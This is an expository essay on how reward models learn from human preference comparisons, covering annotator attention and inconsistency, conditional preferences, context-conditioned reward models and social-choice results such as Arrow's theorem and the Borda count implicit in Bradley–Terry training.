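The test also needs a closed loop of comparisons on the same prompt. If annotators see only two replies per prompt, as is common, their choices can't fail it.

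Passing the cycle test doesn't show that the scores measure quality alone. If annotators favour familiar formats, and this only adds a bonus to each reply's score, the log-odds still add up to zero around every cycle. The scores then fit the annotators' preferences perfectly but measure quality plus formatting.

### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Choices can fail the test because annotators notice some differences more easily than others. Xing's model, which draws on economists' work on people for whom paying attention is costly, is

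log-odds = default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference in value that the annotator would see after considering everything relevant. Attention can vary from pair to pair, and the default covers habits such as favouring the reply shown first. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the scores are the true values rescaled.

In Xing's example, three options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The dinner replies fit this example if A is a long message with its details buried in the middle, while B and C are two lines each. Annotators then miss much of what is good about A, but see at once that B has six seats and C only four. The log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. Most annotators therefore prefer the better option in each pair. But the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and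 back to A sum to e + 5e − e = 5e rather than zero, so no scores fit exactly.

Training produces scores anyway. Set C's score to 0 and call the other two a and b. If annotators compare each pair equally often and e is small, the best fit comes close to minimising

(a − b − e)² + (a − e)² + (b − 5e)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e, so a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3. The reward model ranks B above A because B's decisive win over C raises B's score too much for A's narrow win over B to offset.

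The result holds even when e isn't tiny. With e at 0.4, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Solving the equations exactly gives scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the fitted model predicts that 53% will prefer B to A. More votes in the same proportions won't correct this.

The ranking depends on which comparisons the developer collected as well as on what people wanted. In the small-e approximation, A ranks first if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

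### Hard because close, hard because hidden

Annotators may split evenly between two replies because the comparison is what Xing calls "hard because close", with the replies about equally good, or "hard because hidden", with a large difference that annotators fail to notice. A 50–50 vote between a valid booking and one that exceeds the user's budget in an easily missed way could be "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model gives both replies the same score in either case.

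Xing proves that choices alone can't show which explanation of a preference is correct. A 73% preference for A over B fits a true gap of 1 with attention of 1, or a gap of 2 with attention of 0.5. It also fits two equally good replies and a habit of picking the longer one. The number of votes needed to tell which reply is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires roughly a hundred times as many votes, and no number is enough at zero attention.

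Response times might help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target. Participants differed by a factor of six in how strongly a given gap affected their choices. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

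Kaufmann and colleagues train reward models on this kind of signal. Their method ranks comparisons by response time separately for each annotator, since some people are slower than others. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. However, judging a written reply differs from judging an angle. Someone who overlooks a broken budget may choose quickly and confidently, and the response time would then suggest a strong preference that has nothing to do with the budget.

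### A test on real votes

Xing ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The scored items here are whole models, not single responses. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Random variation alone makes the sums around cycles differ from zero, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial datasets from the best-fitting scores for comparison. The part of the log-odds that no scores could fit made up 4.2% of their total squared size. In the artificial data, this share averaged 2.5%, and the probability of a share of at least 4.2% was 0.008.

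One score per model fits the votes very closely, but not exactly. Using the best-fitting scores instead of the actual percentages loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after correcting for random variation. For comparison, a vote equally likely to go either way carries 1 bit.

The cause is uncertain. The votes pool many prompts and many people, and disagreement between people can produce cycles even when everyone pays attention. Xing also had to rely on the website's selection of pairs. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the result to p = 0.06. The excess was largest for coding prompts, which fits the attention explanation, but the data on each type of prompt were too sparse to be conclusive. Averaging over prompts may also hide larger failures, so the tiny loss doesn't guarantee that one score fits the replies to a single difficult request.

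### Whether the labels measure preferences

All of this assumes that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often don't, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave practically unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion but answers anyway.

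People construct other preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. They also sometimes choose one option but rate the rejected one higher. When that happens, the order of the scores depends on whether a developer asks for choices or ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such effects in two datasets. In PRISM people rated replies from language models, and in PluriHarms they rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the ratings that the same person gave to identical or similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36% of 673 were. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret, because four of its seven prompt pairs differ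 in ways that ought to change the rating. On the other three, which made the same request in different words, 17% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. One person rated two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt and reply. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Changes of mind would produce the same kinds of differences in these data.

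Part of the inconsistency may also come from the rating scale. Someone who rates everything higher on Tuesday than on Monday will contradict their own ratings, but could still prefer the same response in a side-by-side comparison on both days. Most reward models learn from comparisons, which that kind of shift doesn't affect, so the results don't apply directly to them.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency affects group verdicts. They measured each annotator's consistency by comparing how much the person's harm ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as a 13-point shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators, but removing one of two equal halves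 would move the overall average by only about half as much.

The researchers also simulated majority verdicts by drawing five annotators at a time, and report that filtering changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, 17 when they kept only the more consistent annotators and 11 when they kept only the less consistent ones. Some verdicts change whichever half remains, as one would expect with panels of five. The consistency measure may also count a careful annotator as inconsistent, because someone who finds some privacy questions harmless and others serious will vary a lot within the topic.

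The evidence is thus strongest for contested judgements, and we can conclude little from it about ordinary ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that even a preference someone expresses only 75% of the time can be worth learning from. When two differently worded prompts asked for harmless public facts about Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of people rated them within 15 points of each other, compared with 58% for the reactor prompts. Choosing a table for six over a table for four when six people are coming is an easy judgement, like rating the Goldman Sachs prompts. It is harder to judge whether an answer about a public figure is balanced or evasive, but the reward model gives that answer a score in the same form.

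Developers could find out which labels are stable by showing annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Whether dropping or down-weighting unstable labels leads to better reward models is an open question. Repetition would not detect disagreement between annotators about what "helpful" means, since someone who always takes it to mean "informative" will give the same answer twice.

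## Intentions that depend on a condition

A conditional intention is a plan that depends on a fact. A diner who asks for a Friday table "outside if it is dry" wants the terrace in dry weather and the dining room in wet weather. The wish is clear, and only the weather is uncertain.

A conditional intention differs from an uncertain one. If the assistant doesn't know whether the diner likes terraces, a weather forecast won't help, but asking the diner might. A conditional intention also differs from a preference for a compromise, because someone who wants a covered terrace for its own sake wants it in any weather. In data that only compare terraces with dining rooms, all three can show up as the same near-even split.

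The economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgements, from *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), fits the first case. A value judgement is basic for a person if no change in their factual beliefs could make them revise it, and non-basic otherwise. Sen's example, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam discusses in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), is the judgement that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. This judgement is non-basic for someone who would drop it on learning that the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. "The terrace is better than the dining room" is non-basic in the same way.

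Putnam separates such revisions from cases where other reasons outweigh a judgement. A diner may find the terrace nicer and still book inside because the terrace costs $15 more. They still think the terrace is nicer, and a score can handle this by subtracting something for the price. If it rains, however, the diner revises the judgement that the terrace is nicer.

Pitis and colleagues suspect that most comparisons given to annotators require non-basic judgements, meaning ones that depend on the circumstances. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, and good advice about etiquette varies from place to place.

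### One ranking for all weather

Suppose the chance of dry weather is 60%, and the user values the possible bookings as follows.

| Booking | If dry | If wet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| outside | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| inside | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| covered terrace | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| decide on the day | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

If the assistant can only reply "outside" or "inside", "outside" has the higher average. An assistant that follows the averages therefore always books the terrace, and the guests get wet on two days in five. If "decide on the day" is also a possible reply, it ranks first by a wide margin, with an average of 0.92. So one number per reply can rank conditional plans well if the condition is part of the reply.

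The average hides the fact that the user's preference reverses with the weather. The user prefers the terrace by 0.6 when it is dry and inside by 0.8 when it is wet, which averages to a lead of 0.04 for the terrace. Another user might prefer the terrace by 0.04 in all weather. Both have the same average gap, but a plain terrace booking would suit only the second user, because the first would get soaked if Friday were wet.

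The averaged ranking also changes if the chance of dry weather falls below 57%, and it depends on measuring both kinds of weather in the same unit. Halving the two dry values gives averages of 0.30 for outside and 0.44 for inside, which puts inside first. The plan for each kind of weather stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the options within that weather. Needing a common unit is a problem because comparisons alone don't guarantee one across prompts, as Khorasani and colleagues found.

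Sometimes the average is what the user needs. If the restaurant needs a firm answer today and nobody can know Friday's weather, the covered terrace is the right booking, with an average score of 0.70, even though it isn't the best choice in either kind of weather. Averaging is a mistake when the assistant could have read the forecast or waited for it.

Annotators who compare the replies without a forecast have to imagine the weather. Suppose 60% of them picture a dry evening and 40% a wet one, and the values in the table act as Bradley–Terry scores. Then 65% of the first group choose outside, as do 31% of the second, for a total of 51%. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.05, just as it would for two nearly identical replies. (Training on such mixed votes really follows a voting rule and not an average, though here the results are close.)

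### Making the condition an input

The user prefers an outside booking when it is dry and an inside one when it is wet. A single score gives each reply the same number in both kinds of weather, so the order of the two replies never changes and is wrong in at least one kind of weather. An assistant that always picks the higher-scoring reply will therefore sometimes make the wrong booking, and more data won't fix this because each reply would still have only one number.

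The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false for any reward model that receives the forecast, because such a model can use the table's dry values on a dry day and its wet values on a wet one. The argument therefore applies only to scores computed without a relevant input, and only when no reply can state the condition.

Computer scientists studied conditional preferences long before language models. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a formal language for them. The user lists the features of an option and says which other features their preference about each one depends on. They then rank each feature's values for every combination of values of the features it depends on. Each ranking holds only "all else being equal". In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable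 soup.

These statements settle the order of all four dinners. Fish soup with white wine is best, followed by fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit that order. But adding a score for the soup to a separate score for the wine can't produce it, because white would have to score higher than red with one soup and lower with the other. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) similarly notes that soft constraints, which attach a degree of satisfaction to combinations of choices, don't naturally express preferences such as "if they serve meat, then I prefer red wine to white wine".

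A CP-net can leave some pairs of options unranked. If someone prefers a terrace to a dining room and Italian food to Thai, all else being equal, those preferences don't determine whether they would choose Italian food in a dining room or Thai food on a terrace. Giving each option a single score would either rank one above the other or make them equal. Comparing two arbitrary options in a CP-net can also take a great deal of computation, even when finding the best option is quick.

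An intention can also depend on what other options are available. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, showed 647 people two online markets for the same bathroom scale. In one market, 45% chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4, while in the other, which had different competitors, 25% chose seller 3 and 53% chose seller 4. No model that scores each seller separately can fit both results. A reward model that scores one reply at a time has the same limitation unless its input includes the alternatives.

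### Two sources of error

Supplying a condition splits reward modeling into two tasks, scoring the replies correctly under each condition and working out which condition holds. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound on the total error from the errors in these two tasks.

For a given prompt, let p(z) be the true probability of condition z, and G(z) the true gap in value between two replies under z. Let q(z) and g(z) be the model's estimates of the same quantities. The true average gap is the sum of p(z)G(z) over all conditions, and the model's is the sum of q(z)g(z). Adding and subtracting p(z)g(z) splits the difference into two sums:

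Σ p(z)G(z) − Σ q(z)g(z) = Σ p(z)[G(z) − g(z)] + Σ g(z)[p(z) − q(z)]

The size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes, so

|error| ≤ Σ p(z)|G(z) − g(z)| + Σ |g(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|

The first part is the error in judging the replies given the condition, and the second is the error in inferring the condition. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance of dry weather, and a gap between outside and inside of 0.5 when dry and −0.6 when wet. The true values are 60%, 0.6 and −0.8. The judging part is 0.14 and the inference part is 0.11, so the total error can't exceed 0.25. The actual error is 0.13, because the model's average gap is 0.17 and the true one is 0.04.

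When one condition definitely holds and the model guesses a single condition, the inference part is the difference between the model's gaps under the true condition and the guessed one. Here, that difference is 1.1 when the model mistakes a wet day for a dry one. It is zero when the model confuses a Tuesday with a Wednesday, provided it gives each booking the same score on both days.

The derivation assumes that the model's score is an average over conditions, weighted by some set of probabilities q. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that standard training never learns such probabilities. The general bound measures error in the average gap. Even a model with no error gives an average gap of 0.04 and ranks the terrace first, so only the version of the bound for one definite condition helps on Friday.

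More detailed conditions make responses easier to judge, but the conditions themselves become harder to infer. With no conditions, all the difficulty lies in judging the responses. If the condition is "the preferred response is A", judging is trivial, but inferring the condition is as hard as writing the right response. Pitis and colleagues hope for a middle ground where one short description of the user is enough to decide many comparisons.

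### Same prompt, opposite preference

To test whether models can judge responses for a given context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 items. Each prompt has two good responses and two contexts, and each context favours a different response. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. Contexts take two forms. A criterion states what to look for, such as verified nutritional facts. A scenario describes the user, such as a student writing for a nutrition class, so the model must infer what to look for.

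GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the items and filtered out the bad ones. People who checked 100 samples agreed with its labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. Without the context a model can only guess, and every model in the table below scored between 50% and 52%. Accuracy rose a good deal with the context. The last column shows results from another research group's test, in which the context is a system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to an assistant.

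| Model, with context | Criteria | Scenarios | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, an ordinary reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| the same model after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Even the ordinary reward model usually changes its ranking when the context changes, which counters the argument against single scores. Models do worse with scenarios than with criteria, as one would expect if they find it harder to infer what matters than to be told. The retrained model's 98.5% overstates its ability because its training and test items came from the same generator. Its 11-point gain on the other group's system prompts is better evidence that the skill generalizes.

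Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the items are also rather easy once the context is known. They then tried harsher contexts on ordinary preference data, including an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings. A model that follows this instruction should disagree with the original preferences most of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the ordinary reward model still agreed with 65% of them, down from 78% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72% to 39%, and the retrained model's from 77% to 52%. The instruction is strange, but it is about as explicit as a condition can be.

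The same votes came with no record of the users' real circumstances, so GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses. These guesses raised the retrained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%, which suggests that plausible guesses about the user add very little. When GPT-4 could also use the user's vote, accuracy reached 90.9%, but a context written with knowledge of the vote can reveal the answer, so that figure isn't a fair estimate of how much context helps.

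### Newer tests

Later work has looked at conditions that are longer, less direct or mixed with other instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that judge responses, using 842 instructions with an average of more than five constraints each. Some instructions include a system prompt or earlier turns of a conversation, and some have a constraint that applies only under a stated condition. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. All the responses to an instruction come from the same model, so differences in style are little help in telling which is better.

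They scored how well each judge's ranking matched the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. People scored 0.755, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609. None of the dedicated reward models scored above 0.2. Accuracy also fell as the constraints combined in more complex ways. The benchmark covers every sort of constraint, from word counts to tone, so conditions alone can't explain a low score. Still, a reward model that can barely tell which response follows more of the instructions is unlikely to be reliable on an instruction like "outside if it is dry".

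A user's past choices are a less direct kind of context. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a profile of a simulated user from 32 of that user's comparisons. With this profile, their retrained model predicted the user's other preferences 76% of the time, compared with 53% with no profile and 80% with the true one. Many personalised reward models take the raw comparisons as input instead. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such models in *Using Context Is Not Enough* by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the user's history. The swapped history described someone with the opposite tastes, yet 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

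Including the history raised the models' accuracy on one set of training data from about 50% to over 97%, so they were using it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts, such as which topics the user had asked about. Some predictions should stay the same after the swap, since a person with unusual tastes may still prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. But where accuracy without the history is no better than chance, few pairs can have an obviously better response.

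Their remedy uses each past comparison to adjust a small part of the model's weights. It adds a term for the chosen response and subtracts one for the rejected response, so swapping the two labels reverses the adjustment. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than earlier ones.

Assistants tend to apply a preference where it doesn't belong. *PairPref* (2026) gives a model a remembered preference and two situations, only one of which calls for using it. Models got both situations right in 24% to 66% of pairs when picking replies and in 4% to 18% when writing them, although different scoring rules make the two ranges hard to compare. Models usually failed by applying the preference in both situations. In one case, a user who liked pour-over coffee had to choose from what was available, but the model rejected the coffee urn and recommended going to another shop later.

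Even when a model had picked the right reply for both situations in a pair, it used the preference in both of its own replies at least 72% of the time. A reward model that is equally good at picking replies could presumably help train this behavior away, but only if the training data included situations where the preference shouldn't apply.

### Conditions nobody foresaw

All these tests supply the condition that matters, but a real user may never have thought of it. Sen considered asking the person who holds a judgement whether it is basic, but pointed out that the answer may not be conclusive, since nobody has considered every conceivable circumstance. Hypothetical cases can show that a judgement is non-basic, but no number of them can show that it is basic, so in his words "no value judgment is demonstrably basic".

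Suppose wildfire smoke hangs over the terrace on 5% of dry evenings. The user said "outside if it is dry" but would strongly object to being outside in the smoke. If outside is worth 0 in the smoke and inside 0.8, the average values on dry evenings are 0.95 for outside and 0.42 for inside. A reward model that receives only "dry" or "wet" can predict these averages exactly. Both parts of the error bound are then zero, but choosing the option with the higher score still puts the six people outside on smoky evenings.

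A reward model that reads text doesn't need a predefined variable for smoke, as long as the text mentions the smoke. This is an advantage over a fixed collection of reward models, one for each known group or objective. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) criticises such collections because developers have to specify them in advance, and proposes inferring the reward from examples of the user's preferences instead. But a user who has never had to choose a table in wildfire smoke has no examples of that choice to provide.

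Knowing the reason behind the request would help more. Sen describes tracing a non-basic judgement back to the more fundamental one it rests on, and a diner who wants the terrace so that the guests will be comfortable doesn't want it when it is smoky. Comparisons don't record reasons, so the reward model has to infer them from whatever else it has learned. The wish for comfort may also depend on a condition, since the diner might accept the smoke if one of the guests has crossed the country to see the sunset from that terrace.

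## Intentions of several people at once

The dinner guests disagree about food, and a weather forecast would not resolve their disagreement. Papers on disagreement often fail to distinguish three cases that need different remedies.

Several people's intentions can be involved in three kinds of situation. In the first, many annotators judge replies and training merges their judgements into a single score. In the second, an assistant serves many users who want different things, but serves them one at a time. A user who likes short answers isn't in conflict with one who likes long answers, because each gets a separate reply. In the third, one reply has to serve several people, as when an assistant books one restaurant for six guests. A restaurant chain that runs a booking assistant may also want it to recommend the chain's own branches, while the user would be happier elsewhere. These conflicts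 remain even if the assistant knows exactly what everyone wants.

### Arrow's theorem

In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group could turn its members' rankings into one shared ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the conditions he set:

- The method works for any combination of individual rankings.
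- It produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the shared ranking puts A above B.
- The shared order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on what anyone thinks of C. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's preferences become the group's, whatever the others want.

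Scores always satisfy the second condition, because any set of numbers gives a complete and transitive ranking, so a scoring system has to violate one of the others. Serving each user separately makes that user a dictator over their own replies, which nobody minds. The first condition can be dropped if people's rankings are alike in the right way. For example, if the guests care only about price, and each likes a restaurant less the further its price is from their ideal, majority preferences never form a cycle. Nobody wants to give up unanimity, though some methods violate it by accident. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in general, independence is the condition to give up. The theorem also assumes that the method receives only rankings. If it received strengths of preference in a common unit, a developer could average them.

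Without independence, many methods remain, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10, and C beats A 15–8. These results form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest win, A's over B, and ranks B first.

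Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that no single voting rule is right for training an assistant democratically, and wants developers to publish the rule they use. Most developers never chose one, but An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the loss function used to train the reward model acts as a voting rule anyway.

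### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this rule is the Borda count. In their model, each annotator picks the response they value more, and the reward model isn't given the annotator's identity. They define a response's Borda count as the average share of people who prefer it to another response. If developers compare all pairs equally often, have unlimited data and let the reward model give any response any score, one response scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

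The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, slightly changing any one score doesn't reduce the loss. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this means each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher actual win rate. This also explains why reply B overtook the better reply A in the earlier example of uneven attention. B won 64% of its comparisons on average, and A won 60%.

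Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* how this can override a majority. Of five people ranking colours, two put red first, then green, then blue, and three put blue first, then red, then green. If a first choice gets two points, a second choice one and a third choice none, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first.

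A colour earns one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, so red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue wins 6. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

If green is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, so the method violates independence. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each experiment. The model output "red" almost every time after ordinary reward training on three colours, but it output "blue" when trained on red and blue alone.

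Red may be the right answer if the five people are painting a shared room, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two of them. But if each is painting their own room, the assistant should recommend blue to three of them and red to the other two instead of counting votes.

Red's lead also comes entirely from the comparisons with green. With nine shades of green in place of one, red would win 94% of its comparisons and blue would still win 60%. The winner can therefore depend on which responses the developer happened to generate. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites work by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showing that a suitably reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can be robust to such near-copies. Reweighting helps when developers merge many annotators' preferences, because the mix of responses is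 then an accident of sampling, but it doesn't help a user who wants a different colour from the winner.

Borda voting also rewards people for lying about their preferences. This weakness has long been known, and Siththaranjan and colleagues extend the point to annotators. If two of the three people who like blue pretend to like red least, red drops to 5 points and blue wins with 6.

### Why comparisons can't recover average welfare

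Suppose a developer wants the response with the highest average value across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose assistant helps high-school students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from wealthier families and prefer other content, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This makes little difference to the majority but can seriously harm students who need the money.

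Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 point of value from a reply that mentions the grant, and the poorer 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it raises the average by 1.2 points, but 80% of the votes go against it. Now suppose the poorer students gain only 2 points. Mentioning the grant then lowers the average by 0.4 points, so leaving it out is better, but the votes are the same. A method that receives only the votes must give the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. This is the idea behind a theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which holds however many comparisons the developer collects.

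Real choices are less consistent than in this model, because people with a weak preference sometimes pick the reply they like less. How often they do this reveals a little about the strength of their preferences, but the anonymous totals don't separate how strongly people feel from how many feel that way.

The Borda count in effect replaces each person's value for a response with its percentile among all the responses. A response that someone likes better than 90% of the alternatives counts as 0.9, whether it is only slightly better than them or would pay for the person's education. Strong preferences therefore lose much of their weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this has an advantage, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

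The learned ranking matches the average if people's departures from the average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for each one, such as a bell curve of fixed width. The grant reply breaks this condition because people disagree far more about it than about an ordinary reply. Fitting scores to numerical ratings would recover the average, but only if people's ratings measured value in the same unit.

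Every student in this example could get a suitable reply, because each gets a separate one and the reward model could take the family's income as an input, just as it could take the weather forecast. The harm comes from combining the preferences of users with different needs as if they all had to receive the same reply.

### Cycles

Merging several people's preferences can also produce a result that no ranking fits. The earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities can arise from just three people, each with consistent preferences. One ranks three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 3, 1, 2. Two of the three people prefer response 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

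The log-odds around this loop sum to 3 ln 2, so it fails the cycle test. The best-fitting scores are all equal, and they lose about 0.08 bits per comparison relative to the true percentages, about 60 times the corrected figure for the Chatbot Arena votes. Exactly equal scores would at least be fair, but training rarely produces them. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on a three-colour cycle, random differences left green slightly ahead, and the model answered "green" every time.

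Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use a weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry formula. In every pair, the majority's choice must have the higher score, by any margin. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

Liu and colleagues then estimated how common cycles are. For three responses, they randomly drew the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the draws were cyclic. If at least three annotators rank the responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

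If three annotators rank three responses at random, they produce a cycle one time in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

In this result, the number of responses grows, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes it as the number of annotators. Liu and colleagues also prove a version in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a weight, and an annotator fills each place in the ranking by drawing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. In this version, if all the weights differ, adding annotators makes cycles among a fixed set of responses rarer, because the majority becomes more likely to prefer the higher-weight response in each pair.

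The result depends heavily on the assumptions that annotators rank independently and that the weights stay within fixed limits however many responses there are, which gives every response some chance of beating any other. But real annotators nearly all prefer a table for six to a table for four, and any fluent reply to gibberish. A cycle among terrible replies would also do no harm, since the assistant should write none of them. It matters more whether some response beats every other by a majority. Liu and colleagues prove that such a response also becomes unlikely to exist under their assumptions, with a probability that falls roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and n responses. But this proof again assumes that new responses always have a fair chance of beating the old ones.

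### Finer distinctions expose more cycles

Whether a reward model faces a cycle depends on which responses it can distinguish. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes the three responses in the two-thirds cycle by two features, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that receives only the first feature can't distinguish response 1 from response 3. When the results for those two are pooled, they beat response 2 half the time, so the cycle disappears. A model that receives both features can distinguish all three responses, and the cycle returns.

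The paper expresses the misfit between scores and votes as the exact sum of two parts. The first is the information lost when different responses have the same features. The second is the misfit added by forcing the remaining distinctions onto one scale. As a model receives more features, the paper's lower bound on the lost information falls or stays the same, while a bound based on cycles rises or stays the same.

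The experiments used simulated annotators and three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human votes on chatbot conversations. Language models turned each joke, sushi type or reply into a list of numbers, and the researchers varied how many numbers the reward took as input. With more numbers, the loss of information fell and the loss from inconsistency rose, both for ordinary reward models and for direct preference optimisation. The sum of the two losses was often lowest at an intermediate number of inputs.

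Richer representations never worsen the best possible fit, because a reward model can ignore an extra feature. In the two-feature example, the total misfit is 0.08 bits with or without the second feature, which only turns lost information into visible conflict. When the total rises with more features, the cause is presumably limited data or imperfect fitting. A better language model won't remove the conflict, since representing responses in more detail can reveal disagreements that a cruder model would have missed. This applies to merged annotators and to the six guests, but not to a user served alone, whose ranking contains no one else's votes.

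### When everyone agrees and the score doesn't

A score can also misorder two responses that everyone ranks the same way. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, and assumes that each person also ranks responses by such a sum. It tests two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that A score higher than B if everyone prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some weighted sum agrees with the majority on every pair, the method produce that sum's ranking. Bradley–Terry training can fail both requirements, even with everyone's complete rankings, and so can training with many similar loss functions.

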